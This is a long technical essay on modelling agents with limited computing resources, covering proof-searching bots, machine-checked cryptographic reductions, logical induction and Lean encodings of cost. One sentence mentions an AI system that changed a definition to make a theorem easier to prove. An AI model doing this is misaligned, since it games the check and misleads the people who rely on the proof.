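Neither the limit k nor the evaluator restricts how long a search takes. The evaluator's rule for the search instruction tests whether a proof of at most k symbols exists, without going through the possible proofs one by one or counting them against its fuel. A definition like this would let an agent find the best of a million candidates in one step. Lean's kernel still accepts the theorems, because they correctly describe what the programs do under this definition.

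Critch and colleagues write out a search in Python that tries every text in alphabetical order until it finds a proof or reaches the limit. They call this method "terribly inefficient", since its running time is exponential in the length of the proof.

They point out that the order of the search doesn't matter to their theorems. If two copies of DupocBot(k) first try the proof that they cooperate, each can check it and stop in a fraction of a second. They also conjecture that a version with a good search method could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate with its copy.

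Searching in a better order helps only when the search succeeds. Against DefectBot no proof exists, so DupocBot(k) must still check every text within the limit before it can defect, unless it can show some other way that the search will fail. Each program in a match has to act even when its search fails, and most of the interesting behaviour of CupodTrollBot and PrudentBot depends on failed searches.

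The theorems do not apply as they stand to an agent that stops its search after a fixed number of steps. The proof that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy assumes that DupocBot(k) finds a proof of at most k symbols whenever one exists, and a program that stops early may miss it. To cover such a program, a modeller would have to replace "has a proof of at most k symbols" with "the search finds a proof within t steps" and re-prove the rules behind Löb's theorem for the new statement. At least one of these rules could easily fail. Proofs of φ and of φ → ψ always combine into a slightly longer proof of ψ, but a search that finds both quickly may still take a very long time to reach the combined proof.

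## How can a theorem speak of every adversary with limited computing power?

Cryptographers have been proving theorems about bounded agents since the 1980s. Someone with unlimited time could break almost any encryption scheme in everyday use by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore call a scheme secure if no adversary (any program that attacks the scheme) can succeed with more than a small probability within a given limit on computing time. This limits the number of steps an adversary runs, whereas DupocBot(k) is limited in the length of the proofs it may use.

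Barthe traces the model behind most modern security proofs to Goldwasser and Micali. In this model, the adversary and the scheme are both programs that toss coins, and they interact in a game whose rules define a successful attack. Nobody can yet prove outright that a practical encryption scheme resists every fast program, since such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. Cryptographers instead prove a reduction, a method for turning any successful adversary into a solver for a problem believed to be hard.

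### From an attack to a solution

In 1993, Bellare and Rogaway published an encryption scheme that has a short reduction. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random string r and sends the pair f(r), H(r) ⊕ m. Here f is a one-to-one function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret key can easily invert. H is a hash function, and ⊕ flips each bit of m where H(r) has a 1. The proof treats H as a random oracle, which means its values are random strings that the adversary can learn only by asking for them one at a time.

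The adversary chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one selected by a fair coin flip, and guesses which message was encrypted. Its advantage is its probability of guessing correctly minus 1/2.

The solver receives y = f(r) for an unknown random r and has to find r. It works as follows.

1. Run the adversary until it has chosen its messages. Answer its questions about H and write each one in a log.
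2. Draw a random string h, give the adversary the pair y, h as if it were a ciphertext, and let it continue, still keeping the log.
3. Ignore the adversary's guess. Compute f(x) for each x in the log, and return x if f(x) = y.

Until the adversary asks for H(r), the second half of a real ciphertext looks like a random string, so the adversary can do no better than guess at random. Its advantage is therefore at most the probability that it asks for H(r). When it asks, r is in the log and the solver finds it. An adversary that guesses right 60% of the time gives a solver that succeeds at least 10% of the time.

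Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanized Proofs of Adversarial Complexity and Application to Universal Composability*, derive the solver's cost. If the adversary asks at most k questions and computing f once takes t_f steps, the solver's own work is at most

(5 + t_f) × k + 4 steps.

If the adversary runs for 10¹² steps and makes a million oracle queries, and t_f is 1,000, the solver adds 1,005,000,004 steps, or about 0.1%. This count excludes the time the oracle takes to answer, but the solver makes no more queries than the adversary does. So if no program can invert f within 1.002 × 10¹² steps with a probability above one in a million, no such adversary can have an advantage above one in a million.

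Barthe calls a reduction tight when, as here, it adds only small amounts to the running time and the probability. Other reductions multiply them. If we knew only that the adversary's advantage was at most a million times the solver's success probability, we would need an assumption about solvers that succeed once in 10¹² attempts to reach the same conclusion. A scheme may have several reductions, some with a smaller loss of probability and others with a faster solver.

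### Leaving the solver's cost to the reader

The simplest way to check such an argument by machine is to prove the inequality between the two probabilities and leave out the running times. *CryptHOL* (Basin, Lochbihler and Sefidgar, 2017) takes this approach in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which uses classical higher-order logic. This logic has functions and types but no types that depend on values.

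Lochbihler and Sefidgar, in *A Tutorial Introduction to CryptHOL*, work through a variant of ElGamal encryption that also uses a hash function. Its solver also collects the adversary's hash queries. Their theorem has the form

advantage(A) ≤ advantage(reduction(A)),

where reduction is a function that they write out in full. The theorem covers every adversary A that is certain to finish with an answer, whether it takes a second or a billion years.

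CryptHOL has no definition of a feasible adversary, so it can't express the claim that the scheme is secure if the underlying problem is hard. Lochbihler and Sefidgar tell readers to convince themselves that the reduction turns a feasible adversary into a feasible solver. This is easy to see in their example, because the reduction only draws random strings and passes data along. This is harder to see in a proof that chains several reductions, each running the previous one as a subroutine.

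### Counting queries

VCVio, a library for cryptographic proofs in Lean's dependent type theory, counts how often an adversary queries an oracle. According to *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026), an earlier version of VCVio models computations that query oracles with a free monad, and a newer version also supports proofs that two oracles with internal state are indistinguishable.

In a free monad, a computation is either a finished result or a query together with a function that gives the rest of the computation for each possible answer. The queries are part of the data, so Lean can count them without ticks. But an ordinary Lean function chooses the next query, and its work is not counted, as in a cost monad.

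Some theorems need to limit only the number of queries an adversary makes. Suppose a safe has a random 128-bit code, and an oracle answers only whether a guess is right. An adversary with 2⁴⁰ guesses, about a trillion, opens the safe with probability at most 2⁴⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, however much it computes between guesses. Barthe calls this the information-theoretic setting.

Limiting an adversary's queries isn't enough to prove Bellare and Rogaway's scheme secure. An adversary with unlimited time can compute f on one string after another until it finds r, and then read the message with a single query to H. A security theorem for this scheme therefore needs an assumption about how long it takes to invert f, which a query count can't express.

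*Praxis* (2026) proposes a practical form of encryption in which the solution to a puzzle serves as the key, and checks its security proofs in Lean with VCVio. The proofs use the generic group model, where an adversary can combine elements of a mathematical group only through requests to an oracle. Lean counts these requests but cannot express the running time of the adversary or of the reductions. *Praxis* therefore separately lists the reductions' running time among the things its theorems and its claimed 100 bits of security depend on.

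### Proving running times inside the system

*The Foundational Cryptography Framework* (Petcher and Morrisett, 2014) adds running times to a shallow embedding. The framework, FCF, is a library for Rocq, so its host logic is a dependent type theory. Programs in FCF are Rocq functions with added instructions for drawing random bits and querying oracles. Rocq can't measure the running time of a function, so FCF assigns running times by axiom. One axiom sets the running time of the ⊕ operation on strings of c bits to c. Another sets the running time of g followed by f to the sum of their running times, and a third sets the running time of a conditional to that of its test plus that of its slower branch.

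A reader has to trust these axioms. Petcher and Morrisett explain that a proof from them that a function has cost c shows only that some equivalent function has that cost. This weaker claim is compatible with function extensionality.

Their main example is a scheme with a shared secret key k, which sends a random r together with F(k, r) ⊕ m. The function F is pseudorandom, meaning that a bounded adversary can't distinguish F with a random key from a completely random function. For keys of 128 bits, their theorem bounds the solver's cost by

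A₁(x + 640) + A₂(x + 640) + x + 5a + 902.

Here x is the number of steps one oracle query takes, and a is the number needed to set up the adversary's second stage. A₁ and A₂ give the number of steps in the adversary's two stages when a query takes the number of steps in brackets. With a million queries, the 640 extra steps per query add 640 million steps. Petcher and Morrisett note that the bound counts some steps more than once.

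FCF has also been applied to deployed software. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) uses it to prove that a random number generator in mbedTLS, a cryptographic library, produces pseudorandom output.

The cost logic of Barbosa and colleagues extends EasyCrypt, a standalone proof assistant for cryptography with its own higher-order logic. EasyCrypt users previously checked each solver's running time by hand. In the new logic, they can prove statements of the form {φ} s {ψ | c}, which means that if φ holds before program s runs, then s makes ψ true within the limits c. The list c separately limits the program's own steps and its calls to each unknown procedure. For the solver above, the limits are (5 + t_f) × k + 4 steps, one call to each stage of the adversary, and k calls to the oracle.

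In this system, a theorem about every bounded adversary quantifies over program modules of a certain type. The type limits how many steps each of the adversary's procedures may take and how often it may call the oracle. It also bars the adversary from certain parts of memory. The solver's bound depends on this memory restriction, because an adversary with access to the log could add a billion entries, and the solver would have to compute f on all of them.

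Barbosa and colleagues use the logic to prove theorems about combining protocols. One protocol can safely replace another if some program, called a simulator, makes the second look like the first to any bounded observer. Suppose protocol 1 can replace protocol 2, and protocol 2 can replace protocol 3. To conclude that protocol 1 can replace protocol 3, one treats the observer and the first simulator as a single larger observer. If the observer takes 10¹² steps and the simulator takes 10⁹, the guarantee for protocols 2 and 3 has to cover observers that take 1.001 × 10¹² steps. Without a bound on the simulator, that guarantee might not apply.

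Barbosa and colleagues prove that their rules are sound, but EasyCrypt cannot check this itself. Barthe explains that EasyCrypt has no internal definition of how its programs run, which makes it easier to add new logics. Its predecessor CertiCrypt, a Rocq library, uses a deep embedding with a semantics that counts the resources programs use, so Rocq itself contains the definition of a resource bound. Petcher and Morrisett found proofs in CertiCrypt time-consuming. Among frameworks for cryptographic proofs, Barthe's survey of July 2026 describes facilities for resource use only in EasyCrypt and CertiCrypt. The survey also covers FCF, CryptHOL and SSProve, a Rocq library that builds security games from reusable modules.

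### Bounds for one key length and bounds in the limit

The theorems so far are concrete, meaning they relate particular numbers of steps to particular probabilities. For the scheme with a shared key of η bits, Petcher and Morrisett prove that the adversary's advantage is at most the solver's advantage against F plus q/2^η, where q is the number of queries. The second term accounts for the chance that the r in the challenge also occurs in another ciphertext. With η = 128 and 2⁴⁰ queries, this term is 2⁻⁸⁸.

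An asymptotic theorem states that, as η grows, every adversary running in time polynomial in η has negligible advantage, meaning that for every c the advantage eventually falls below 1/η^c. Petcher and Morrisett derive such a theorem from their concrete one, so the reader no longer has to inspect the solver or judge whether the final probability is small enough. They define the permitted adversaries through their cost axioms, though a type that guarantees polynomial time could also be used. The whole proof takes about 1,500 lines, plus 500 lines of reusable arguments.

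CryptHOL also has asymptotic theorems, but each concerns one adversary at a time. If the solver built from that adversary has a negligible advantage, so does the adversary. This avoids having to define polynomial time.

An asymptotic theorem doesn't guarantee security at any particular key length. For example, an attack has negligible advantage even if it always succeeds against keys of up to 10,000 bits, as long as it succeeds with probability 2^(−η) against longer keys of η bits. Someone choosing a key length therefore needs the concrete bound.

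### Attacks with the answer built in

A reduction is often described as showing that for every adversary there exists a solver that does at least as well. Barbosa and colleagues point out that this claim is useless without a bound on the computing resources the solver may use. An adversary can always win against a scheme that sends every message unencrypted, but a solver can also invert f with certainty by trying every string, so the claim holds even though the scheme has no security.

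Limiting the number of steps a solver may take rules out this search, but a solver may still contain the answer. Let h be a fixed hash function with 256-bit outputs. There are twice as many 257-bit strings as outputs, so two different strings x and x′ must have the same output. Such a pair is called a collision. For a good hash function, finding one should take about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of h, which is far beyond any computer. Yet there is a program that prints x and x′ in about 514 steps.

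The assumption "no program finds a collision for h within 10¹² steps" is therefore false. Any theorem that assumes it is vacuous, and every scheme, secure or not, has a fast solver that does at least as well as any adversary. Switching to a deep embedding doesn't help, because the program still runs in about 514 steps. The 2¹²⁸ evaluations used to find its text happen before it starts, so they don't count towards its running time. In FCF, even a program that searches for the collision could count as fast, because it is equivalent to a program that prints the same answer.

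Petcher and Morrisett consider their existential reading of cost sufficient because they only need to show that an effective procedure exists. This is reasonable when the problem contains a random choice made after the program is fixed. With 2¹²⁸ possible keys, a program that stores answers for a million of them has almost no chance of being given one of those keys. But the hash functions in common use have no key, so a program can store a collision in advance. Considering ever longer outputs helps only if a single program has to handle all lengths, since it can't store infinitely many collisions. FCF's polynomial-time class allows a different program for each length, and each can store a collision for its own length.

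An explicit reduction avoids the problem by giving the solver as a specific program C[A], which runs the adversary A as a subroutine. Suppose C[A] prints a collision for h whenever A breaks some scheme. Anyone with such an A could run C[A] and find a collision in little more time than the attack takes. The reduction is informative even though a program that prints a collision exists, because nobody knows how to write that program down.

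The reduction must name the solver and spell out its steps. In a shallow embedding, a modeller could define C[A] to ignore A and return findCollision(h), where findCollision is an ordinary function that searches all pairs of strings. This solver would satisfy a theorem that doesn't limit computation. If the modeller has to write C[A] as a program in which every operation counts towards a bound, the search exceeds the bound, and the modeller can't hard-code a collision without knowing one. So a reader has to inspect the solver in a CryptHOL-style reduction, while EasyCrypt's cost logic can check most of what that reader would look for.

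Bounded optimality has the same difficulty but lacks this remedy. The best program for Russell and Subramanian's chess computer may contain a table of moves that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, yet that program is still the standard for every other program on the machine.

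## Can beliefs about unproved mathematics under a time limit be stated in type theory?

A proof search with a limit either finds a proof or doesn't. An agent that has to act often needs something in between, because it may have to bet on a conjecture or decide whether to trust an unfamiliar program while it still has no proof. Levine describes this as a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what the agent knows.

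### A distant digit of π

The definition of π determines whether its 10^1,000,000th digit is a 7, and no observation of the world would help an agent find out. An agent with no quick way to find the digit should still give a probability of about 10% to its being a 7, because about one in ten digits of π seems to be a 7. If the agent ever computes the digit, it should change that probability to 0 or 1.

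Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow the 10%, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with digit number 87,653. If this digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so an agent certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit. I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950. Later writers suggested applying the requirement only after the agent has proved the implication, but that doesn't determine what the agent should believe before then.

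### Beliefs as prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A belief of 50% in φ on day n means that anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day. The reasoner is the program that sets new prices every day.

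A slow deductive process supplies theorems as a growing sequence of finite sets of sentences. In the main example, the set for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. These are the sentences φ for which □ₙφ is true, so the day number is a limit on proof length, like the k in DupocBot(k).

A trader is a program that produces its orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. For each sentence, it writes an expression for the number of shares to buy or sell, which may refer to all prices up to that day. The expression may use only rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted form of division, so small changes in price always lead to small changes in the order.

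This continuity is necessary because of sentences such as χ, "the price of χ is below 50 cents today". A trader that bought χ whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would make money at any price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge whether a trader exploits the market by valuing its holdings in every "world". A world assigns true or false to sentences, consistently with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over all days and worlds, are bounded below but not above.

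Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader's worst position is a loss of $4.50 on day 9. On day 10 it is $5 ahead, and it gains another 50 cents each day after. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose it buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears as a theorem, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

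The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

Many properties follow from this condition. For example, suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … whose proofs are very long. The price of φₙ on day n must then approach $1, even if the deductive process takes until day 2ⁿ to prove φₙ. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 95 cents, wait for the proof, and repeat. It would earn at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1.

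The result about π needs digits that are too far out for the traders to compute. A program can compute digit number n in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute it on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out. They assume that no permitted strategy can pick out an infinite subsequence of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of the nth claim on day n then approaches 10 cents.

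### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. On day n, their algorithm sets prices as follows.

1. List all pairs of a Turing machine and a polynomial p. Run each machine for at most p(n) steps, and count it as placing no order if it hasn't finished. This is an evaluator with fuel. The list contains every polynomial-time trader and no others.
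2. For each trader and each whole number b, make a version that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
3. Add up the orders of all these versions, giving trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.
4. Find prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

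Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market. If a single trader exploited the market, its share of the combined gains would grow without limit, while the other traders could lose at most $2 in total. The combined trader would then exploit the market too, which is impossible.

The prices in step 4 come from a fixed-point argument, which uses a map from lists of prices to lists of prices. The map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts off the result at 0 and 1. This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list unchanged. At those prices the combined trader places no order, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, and neither order can make a profit.

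Suppose one trader orders 0.1 − p shares in φ at price p, and another orders 0.4 − p. With weights of 1/4 and 1/8, their combined order is 0.075 − 0.375p, which is zero at a price of 20 cents. At that price, the first trader sells exactly what the second buys. The price is an average of their opinions, with twice as much weight on the first. If one of them keeps losing, its versions run out of money one after another, and its influence on the price falls.

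The exact fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices one by one until one meets the condition in step 4. It can check this condition because only finitely many sentences occur in the orders.

### Why the reasoner needs more time than the traders

Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on the algorithm's running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They also say the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical".

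Even if the orders mention only 20 sentences, a search that tries every price in whole cents has 101²⁰ lists of prices to consider, or about 10⁴⁰. For each list, it may have to check about a million (2²⁰) assignments of true and false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because the permitted gain halves every day.

A better search could take less time, but no logical inductor for a theory like Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents".

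1. A polynomial-time trader can run the reasoner's own program and learn the price of χₙ before it places its order.
2. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true, and the trader orders one share. Otherwise χₙ is false, and it sells one. The order is a fixed number that doesn't vary with the price, so it is continuous.
3. Either way, the trader risks at most 50 cents and gains at least 50 cents once the deductive process settles χₙ.
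4. The trader then does the same with a later sentence. Its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

This argument adds trading to the one about the agent that does the opposite of its prediction. The reasoner has to be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. The criterion limits the traders' running time and the rate at which theorems arrive, but the prices only have to be computable. Cryptographers also limit the adversary's running time, but their schemes have to run quickly too.

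A "day" is therefore not a unit of time. In the Peano arithmetic example, finding all theorems with proofs of at most n characters by trying every text takes exponential time, before the reasoner sets any price. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit on traders, such as n² steps, would allow a faster but "dumber" reasoner.

### The criterion as a type

In Lean, the definitions could look like this:

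```
def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Market) (D : Process) : Prop :=
  (∃ b, ∀ n w, Fits D n w → b ≤ worth T P n w) ∧
  (∀ c, ∃ n w, Fits D n w ∧ c < worth T P n w)

def LogicalInductor (P : Market) (D : Process) : Prop :=
  ∀ T : Trader, PolyTime T → ¬ Exploits T P D
```

Here `Fits D n w` means that world `w` fits the theorems of day `n`, and `worth T P n w` is the value of the trader's holdings in that world. A trader has type `Nat → Strategy`, where a `Strategy` is a piece of syntax with its own evaluator, as in a deep embedding. The existence theorem is that for every computable `D` there is a computable `P` with `LogicalInductor P D`. Computability has to be an explicit condition on `D` and `P` because Lean's classical axioms allow functions that no program computes.

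The difficult part is PolyTime, but function extensionality causes no trouble here, because PolyTime requires only that some fast program computes T. Two traders that place the same orders make the same profit, so the criterion doesn't need to distinguish between fast and slow programs for the same trader.

The evidence for PolyTime could be a Turing machine with a proof that it takes at most p(n) steps for day n. This matches the published definition and makes the existence theorem fairly convenient to prove, because the algorithm already lists machines and runs them with fuel. Deriving the properties of logical inductors would be harder, because each proof constructs a particular trader, such as the one that waits for long proofs, and someone would have to write that trader as a Turing machine and prove its time bound.

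A cost monad would make such traders easy to write, but it would make the existence theorem false. Suppose a trader has type Nat → TimeM Strategy, with a proof that it records at most p(n) ticks on day n. It can still compute the price of χₙ in an ordinary function, which records no ticks, and so exploit any computable market. The algorithm would also fail at its first step, because no list can contain every function of this type.

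Atkey's type R(Nat → Strategy), which contains only polynomial-time functions, excludes that trader. The input n also has size n, as it does for Garrabrant and colleagues. The type doesn't supply the source code that the algorithm needs to run, but Atkey's suggested axiom that such code exists would be enough, because the proof only has to show that every trader occurs somewhere in the list, not compute its position. If someone implemented the language, this option would offer both easy programming and a true theorem.

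### What a machine-checked proof would need

With machines as evidence, the existence proof needs the following from a library:

- an evaluator for Turing machines with fuel, and a list of all pairs of a machine and a polynomial;
- exact rational arithmetic, since the algorithm has to compare prices and gains, which no program can always do for real numbers;
- a proof, by induction on the syntax of strategies, that every order is continuous and has a computable maximum size;
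- a procedure for checking whether a partial assignment of true and false fits a finite set of theorems;
- Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, or a weaker result about approximate fixed points.

Brouwer's theorem only shows that the search for prices will end, and it isn't part of the program. Lean accepts an open-ended search as a total function once it has such a proof. The proof guarantees that the search will find an answer, but it doesn't limit how long the search will take.

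The theorem covers any deductive process, so its proof doesn't need Peano arithmetic or Gödel coding. Results about a reasoner's beliefs about itself need both, and Lean users already have some work to build on. Formalized Formal Logic, the project behind the Foundation library, lists a December 2024 talk by Shogo Saito on proving Gödel's first and second incompleteness theorems in Lean.

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of either logical induction's existence theorem or the properties that follow from its criterion. The AI Safety Formalization Atlas, maintained by Mario Brčić, may contain partial work. Levine describes it as a collection of machine-checked Lean proofs relevant to AI safety but doesn't list its contents. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, an undated request for between $7,000 and $30,000, includes logical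 induction among its candidates for formalization. The applicant, a mathematician, would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand, having seen an AI system change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and would leave most of the proofs to AI systems. The request had attracted no bids.

### From the limit to a deadline

The theorem about π guarantees that the price approaches 10 cents, but not that it gets close by any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so a reasoner could price every sentence at zero for the first billion days and still meet the criterion.

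They also prove that no computable function gives, for every theorem φ and every margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let a program decide whether any sentence of arithmetic is provable, which no program can do. The program would search for a proof of the sentence and, in parallel, for a margin ε and a day after the one the function gives on which the price is 1 − ε or lower. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is unprovable, the second succeeds, because the price of an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below $1.

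No single rule can therefore cover all sentences, but guarantees about particular traders are still possible, and the algorithm already provides some. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2, so trader number k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1, that is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. The trader would take about 10³⁰³ days to reach this limit if it earned a steady 5 cents a day, but only about 70,000 days if it reinvested and increased its money by 1% a day. The reasoner must therefore stop offering trader number 1,000 a reliable 1% a day within about 70,000 days.

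That bound holds at a definite time, but the time is measured in days, and nobody has bounded the number of steps in a day. A theorem for a fixed deadline would have to limit the reasoner's own steps. An example could be that a certain program sets prices for a thousand given claims within 10¹² steps, and that no trader whose program is at most 500 bits long and runs for at most a million steps can then turn $1 into more than $20. Lean can express this directly with a deep embedding, using one evaluator for the reasoner's program and another for the traders'.

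The length of a trader's program must be bounded, because otherwise some trader has all thousand answers stored in its program, just as a cryptographic attack can have a collision stored in it. A polynomial-time trader can't do this in the limit theorem, because a finite program can't store infinitely many answers that the trader has no fast way to work out.

For the digits of π, such a theorem would also need a numerical assumption about how well a short, fast program can predict them. That assumption would be hard to prove, since nobody has even proved that a tenth of the digits are 7s.

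## Which idealisations of unbounded agents does a resource bound remove?

A resource bound removes an idealised assumption if no agent within the bound can satisfy the assumption. It merely moves the assumption if the assumption is still present in something the modeller supplies, such as the choice of which operations to count. Otherwise it leaves the assumption in place. Which of these happens depends on the encoding and, for some of the five assumptions, also on the machine that runs the agent.

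### Knowing every logical consequence

A cost monad leaves logical omniscience untouched. An ordinary Lean function can use the law of excluded middle to branch on any statement, even one that no program could decide:

```
open Classical in
noncomputable def oracle (p : Prop) (a b : Action) : TimeM Action :=
  pure (if p then a else b)
```

This agent chooses a if p is true and b if p is false, and it records no ticks. If p is the Riemann hypothesis, the agent chooses correctly on an open problem and still has the type Within 40. A modeller can reject definitions marked noncomputable, but the remaining functions may run for any length of time without recording a tick.

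A type that guarantees polynomial time rules out an oracle for provability in arithmetic, because no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable. No agent of such a type therefore knows all the consequences of the axioms. For any single sentence, however, the type still contains an agent that answers correctly, since a program that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" are both fast, and one of them is right. Fuelled program text has the same exception, but a limit on length keeps it small, because 1,000 bits of text cannot store arbitrary answers to more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

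With either encoding, the agent knows only what its program computes or stores. DupocBot is an exception because its search instruction finds any short enough proof without using fuel. None of the three encodings determines what an agent should believe before it has an answer. Logical induction does, but its reasoner is slower than the traders that try to exploit it.

### Free deliberation

All three encodings can quantify thinking, but a limit on thinking differs from a penalty for it. Under a limit of 40 steps, the 39th step doesn't reduce the value of the agent's decision, but a 41st makes the decision worthless. Russell and Subramanian treat limits and penalties separately. They prove that if each second reduces the value of the result by c, the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting c times its running time. For the mail sorter with c = 0.05, rule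 A is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, B is worth 0.25 and C is worth 0.35. C is therefore best under this penalty, whereas a deadline of 6 seconds favours B. They add that a constant penalty per second can approximate a real one only over short times, because the total would eventually exceed anything the agent could gain.

Costs may also change while the agent is thinking. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) models agents that query external tools, where the cost of a query rises with network congestion and the delay so far. A cost monad can express costs that depend on earlier results, but it needs the congestion as an input.

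A cost monad counts only the work marked with a tick. A polynomial-time type counts all work but doesn't limit any single decision. Mannucci and Thuro's explicit bounds do. Their dependent system also includes an overall budget r in every typing judgement, but they call it "operationally inert" because no rule uses it to cut off a derivation. The certificate type □₄₀ enforces the limit instead.

### A world that does not wait

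*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which is subject to gravity even while it thinks. It must either use energy to stay in place or deal with having moved. The type TimeM Action can't express this, because it contains only an action and a number, and doesn't represent how the world changes while the agent thinks.

Bounded optimality does include such a world. In the definition of Russell and Subramanian, time advances in whole steps, and two things happen at each step:

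- the machine M runs the agent's program l for one step, which takes the program's internal state and the current observation and produces a new internal state and an action;
- the environment E moves to a new state, which depends on its old state and the agent's action.

While the program is still computing, its action may be a null action, and the environment continues to change. V(l, M, E) is the value of the resulting history. The bounded-optimal program has the highest expected V among all programs that M can run.

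This definition translates into a type of environments that advance with every tick:

```
structure World where
  State : Type
  next  : State → Option Action → State

def wait (W : World) : Nat → W.State → W.State
  | 0, s => s
  | n + 1, s => wait W n (W.next s none)

def outcome (W : World) (s : W.State) (m : TimeM Action) : W.State :=
  W.next (wait W m.time s) (some m.ret)
```

Here `none` is the null action. The function `outcome` advances the world once for each tick the agent records, then applies the agent's action. No such function exists in calf for a world where delay matters, because behaviour in calf cannot depend on the number of ticks recorded.

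Other type systems already track delays. In *When Programs Have to Watch Paint Dry*, Ahman (2022) gives each operation an execution time and lets the code after it rely on that much time having passed. A type checker can then ensure that a robot arm doesn't assemble painted parts before they are dry. An expiring option needs the opposite guarantee, that not too much time has passed.

### An option that disappears at step 20

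Suppose the action-scoring agent has six candidates, whose scores are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Scoring a candidate takes 5 steps and a comparison takes 1. An action after step 40 is worth nothing, and one known candidate disappears at step 20, after which choosing it is also worth nothing. The best of n such scores is n/(n + 1) on average, which gives the value of four possible programs:

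- Score all six and choose the best. This takes 35 steps. The best candidate is the one that has disappeared one time in six, so the program is worth 5/6 × 6/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71.
- Score the expiring candidate and two others, then choose the best at step 17. This is worth 3/4.
- Ignore the expiring candidate and score the other five in 29 steps. This is worth 5/6, or about 0.83.
- Score the expiring candidate first and take it if its score is above 5/6. Otherwise score the other five. This takes at most 35 steps and is worth 1/6 × 11/12 + 5/6 × 5/6 = 61/72, or about 0.85.

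If the world stayed the same while the program ran, scoring all six would be the best program, with a value of 6/7, or about 0.86, but in the changing world it is the worst of the four. All four have the type Within 40, so that type doesn't help a modeller choose between them, and the modeller has to compare their outcomes in the world.

The program that returns `bestOf candidates` still does its computation without any time passing in the model. It records no ticks, so `outcome` lets it act at step 0, when all six options are available, and it gets 0.86. In a cost monad, the world does not change during work that records no ticks. Fuelled program text avoids this if the evaluator advances the world by one step after each instruction.

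Running the program and the world side by side also lets the agent observe changes as it thinks. An agent in TimeM receives its input once, before it starts. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter also needs input while it is computing, because it stops when a signal announces the next letter and uses the best recommendation it has so far.

Sometimes the agent doesn't know its deadline until it has finished planning. In *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023), each action has a latest start time, and the agent must complete a plan before starting the plan's first action. The deadline therefore depends on which actions the plan contains. Dividing time equally between plans can be a mistake. If two plans each need 12 steps of work and must start by step 20, an agent that alternates between them finishes neither in time, though it could have finished one by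 working on it alone.

### From steps to seconds

A step count predicts whether an agent meets a deadline only if steps correspond to time. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio 2026) presents a method for bounding the cost of imperative programs, with proofs checked in Lean. It leaves one assumption unproved, that one unit of cost takes one unit of time, and calls this "a property of the target, not a theorem", where the target is the processor that runs the program.

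The assumption is reasonable for a processor on which each instruction has a maximum duration that doesn't depend on what ran before. On most everyday computers, the time a read takes does depend on what ran before, because they keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If a read takes 4 processor cycles from the cache and 200 from main memory, five reads take between 20 and 1,000 cycles. Counting 200 cycles for every read would be safe in this simple case, but it would exclude many agents that would finish on time. Dall'Olio notes that processors with caches or speculative execution generally have no such fixed time for each instruction, and that the timing analysis has to be done on the compiled program.

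Other programs may also interrupt the agent. If the agent needs C steps, and interruption number k takes at most c_k steps and recurs at intervals of at least T_k, then Dall'Olio proves that the agent finishes within R steps for any R with

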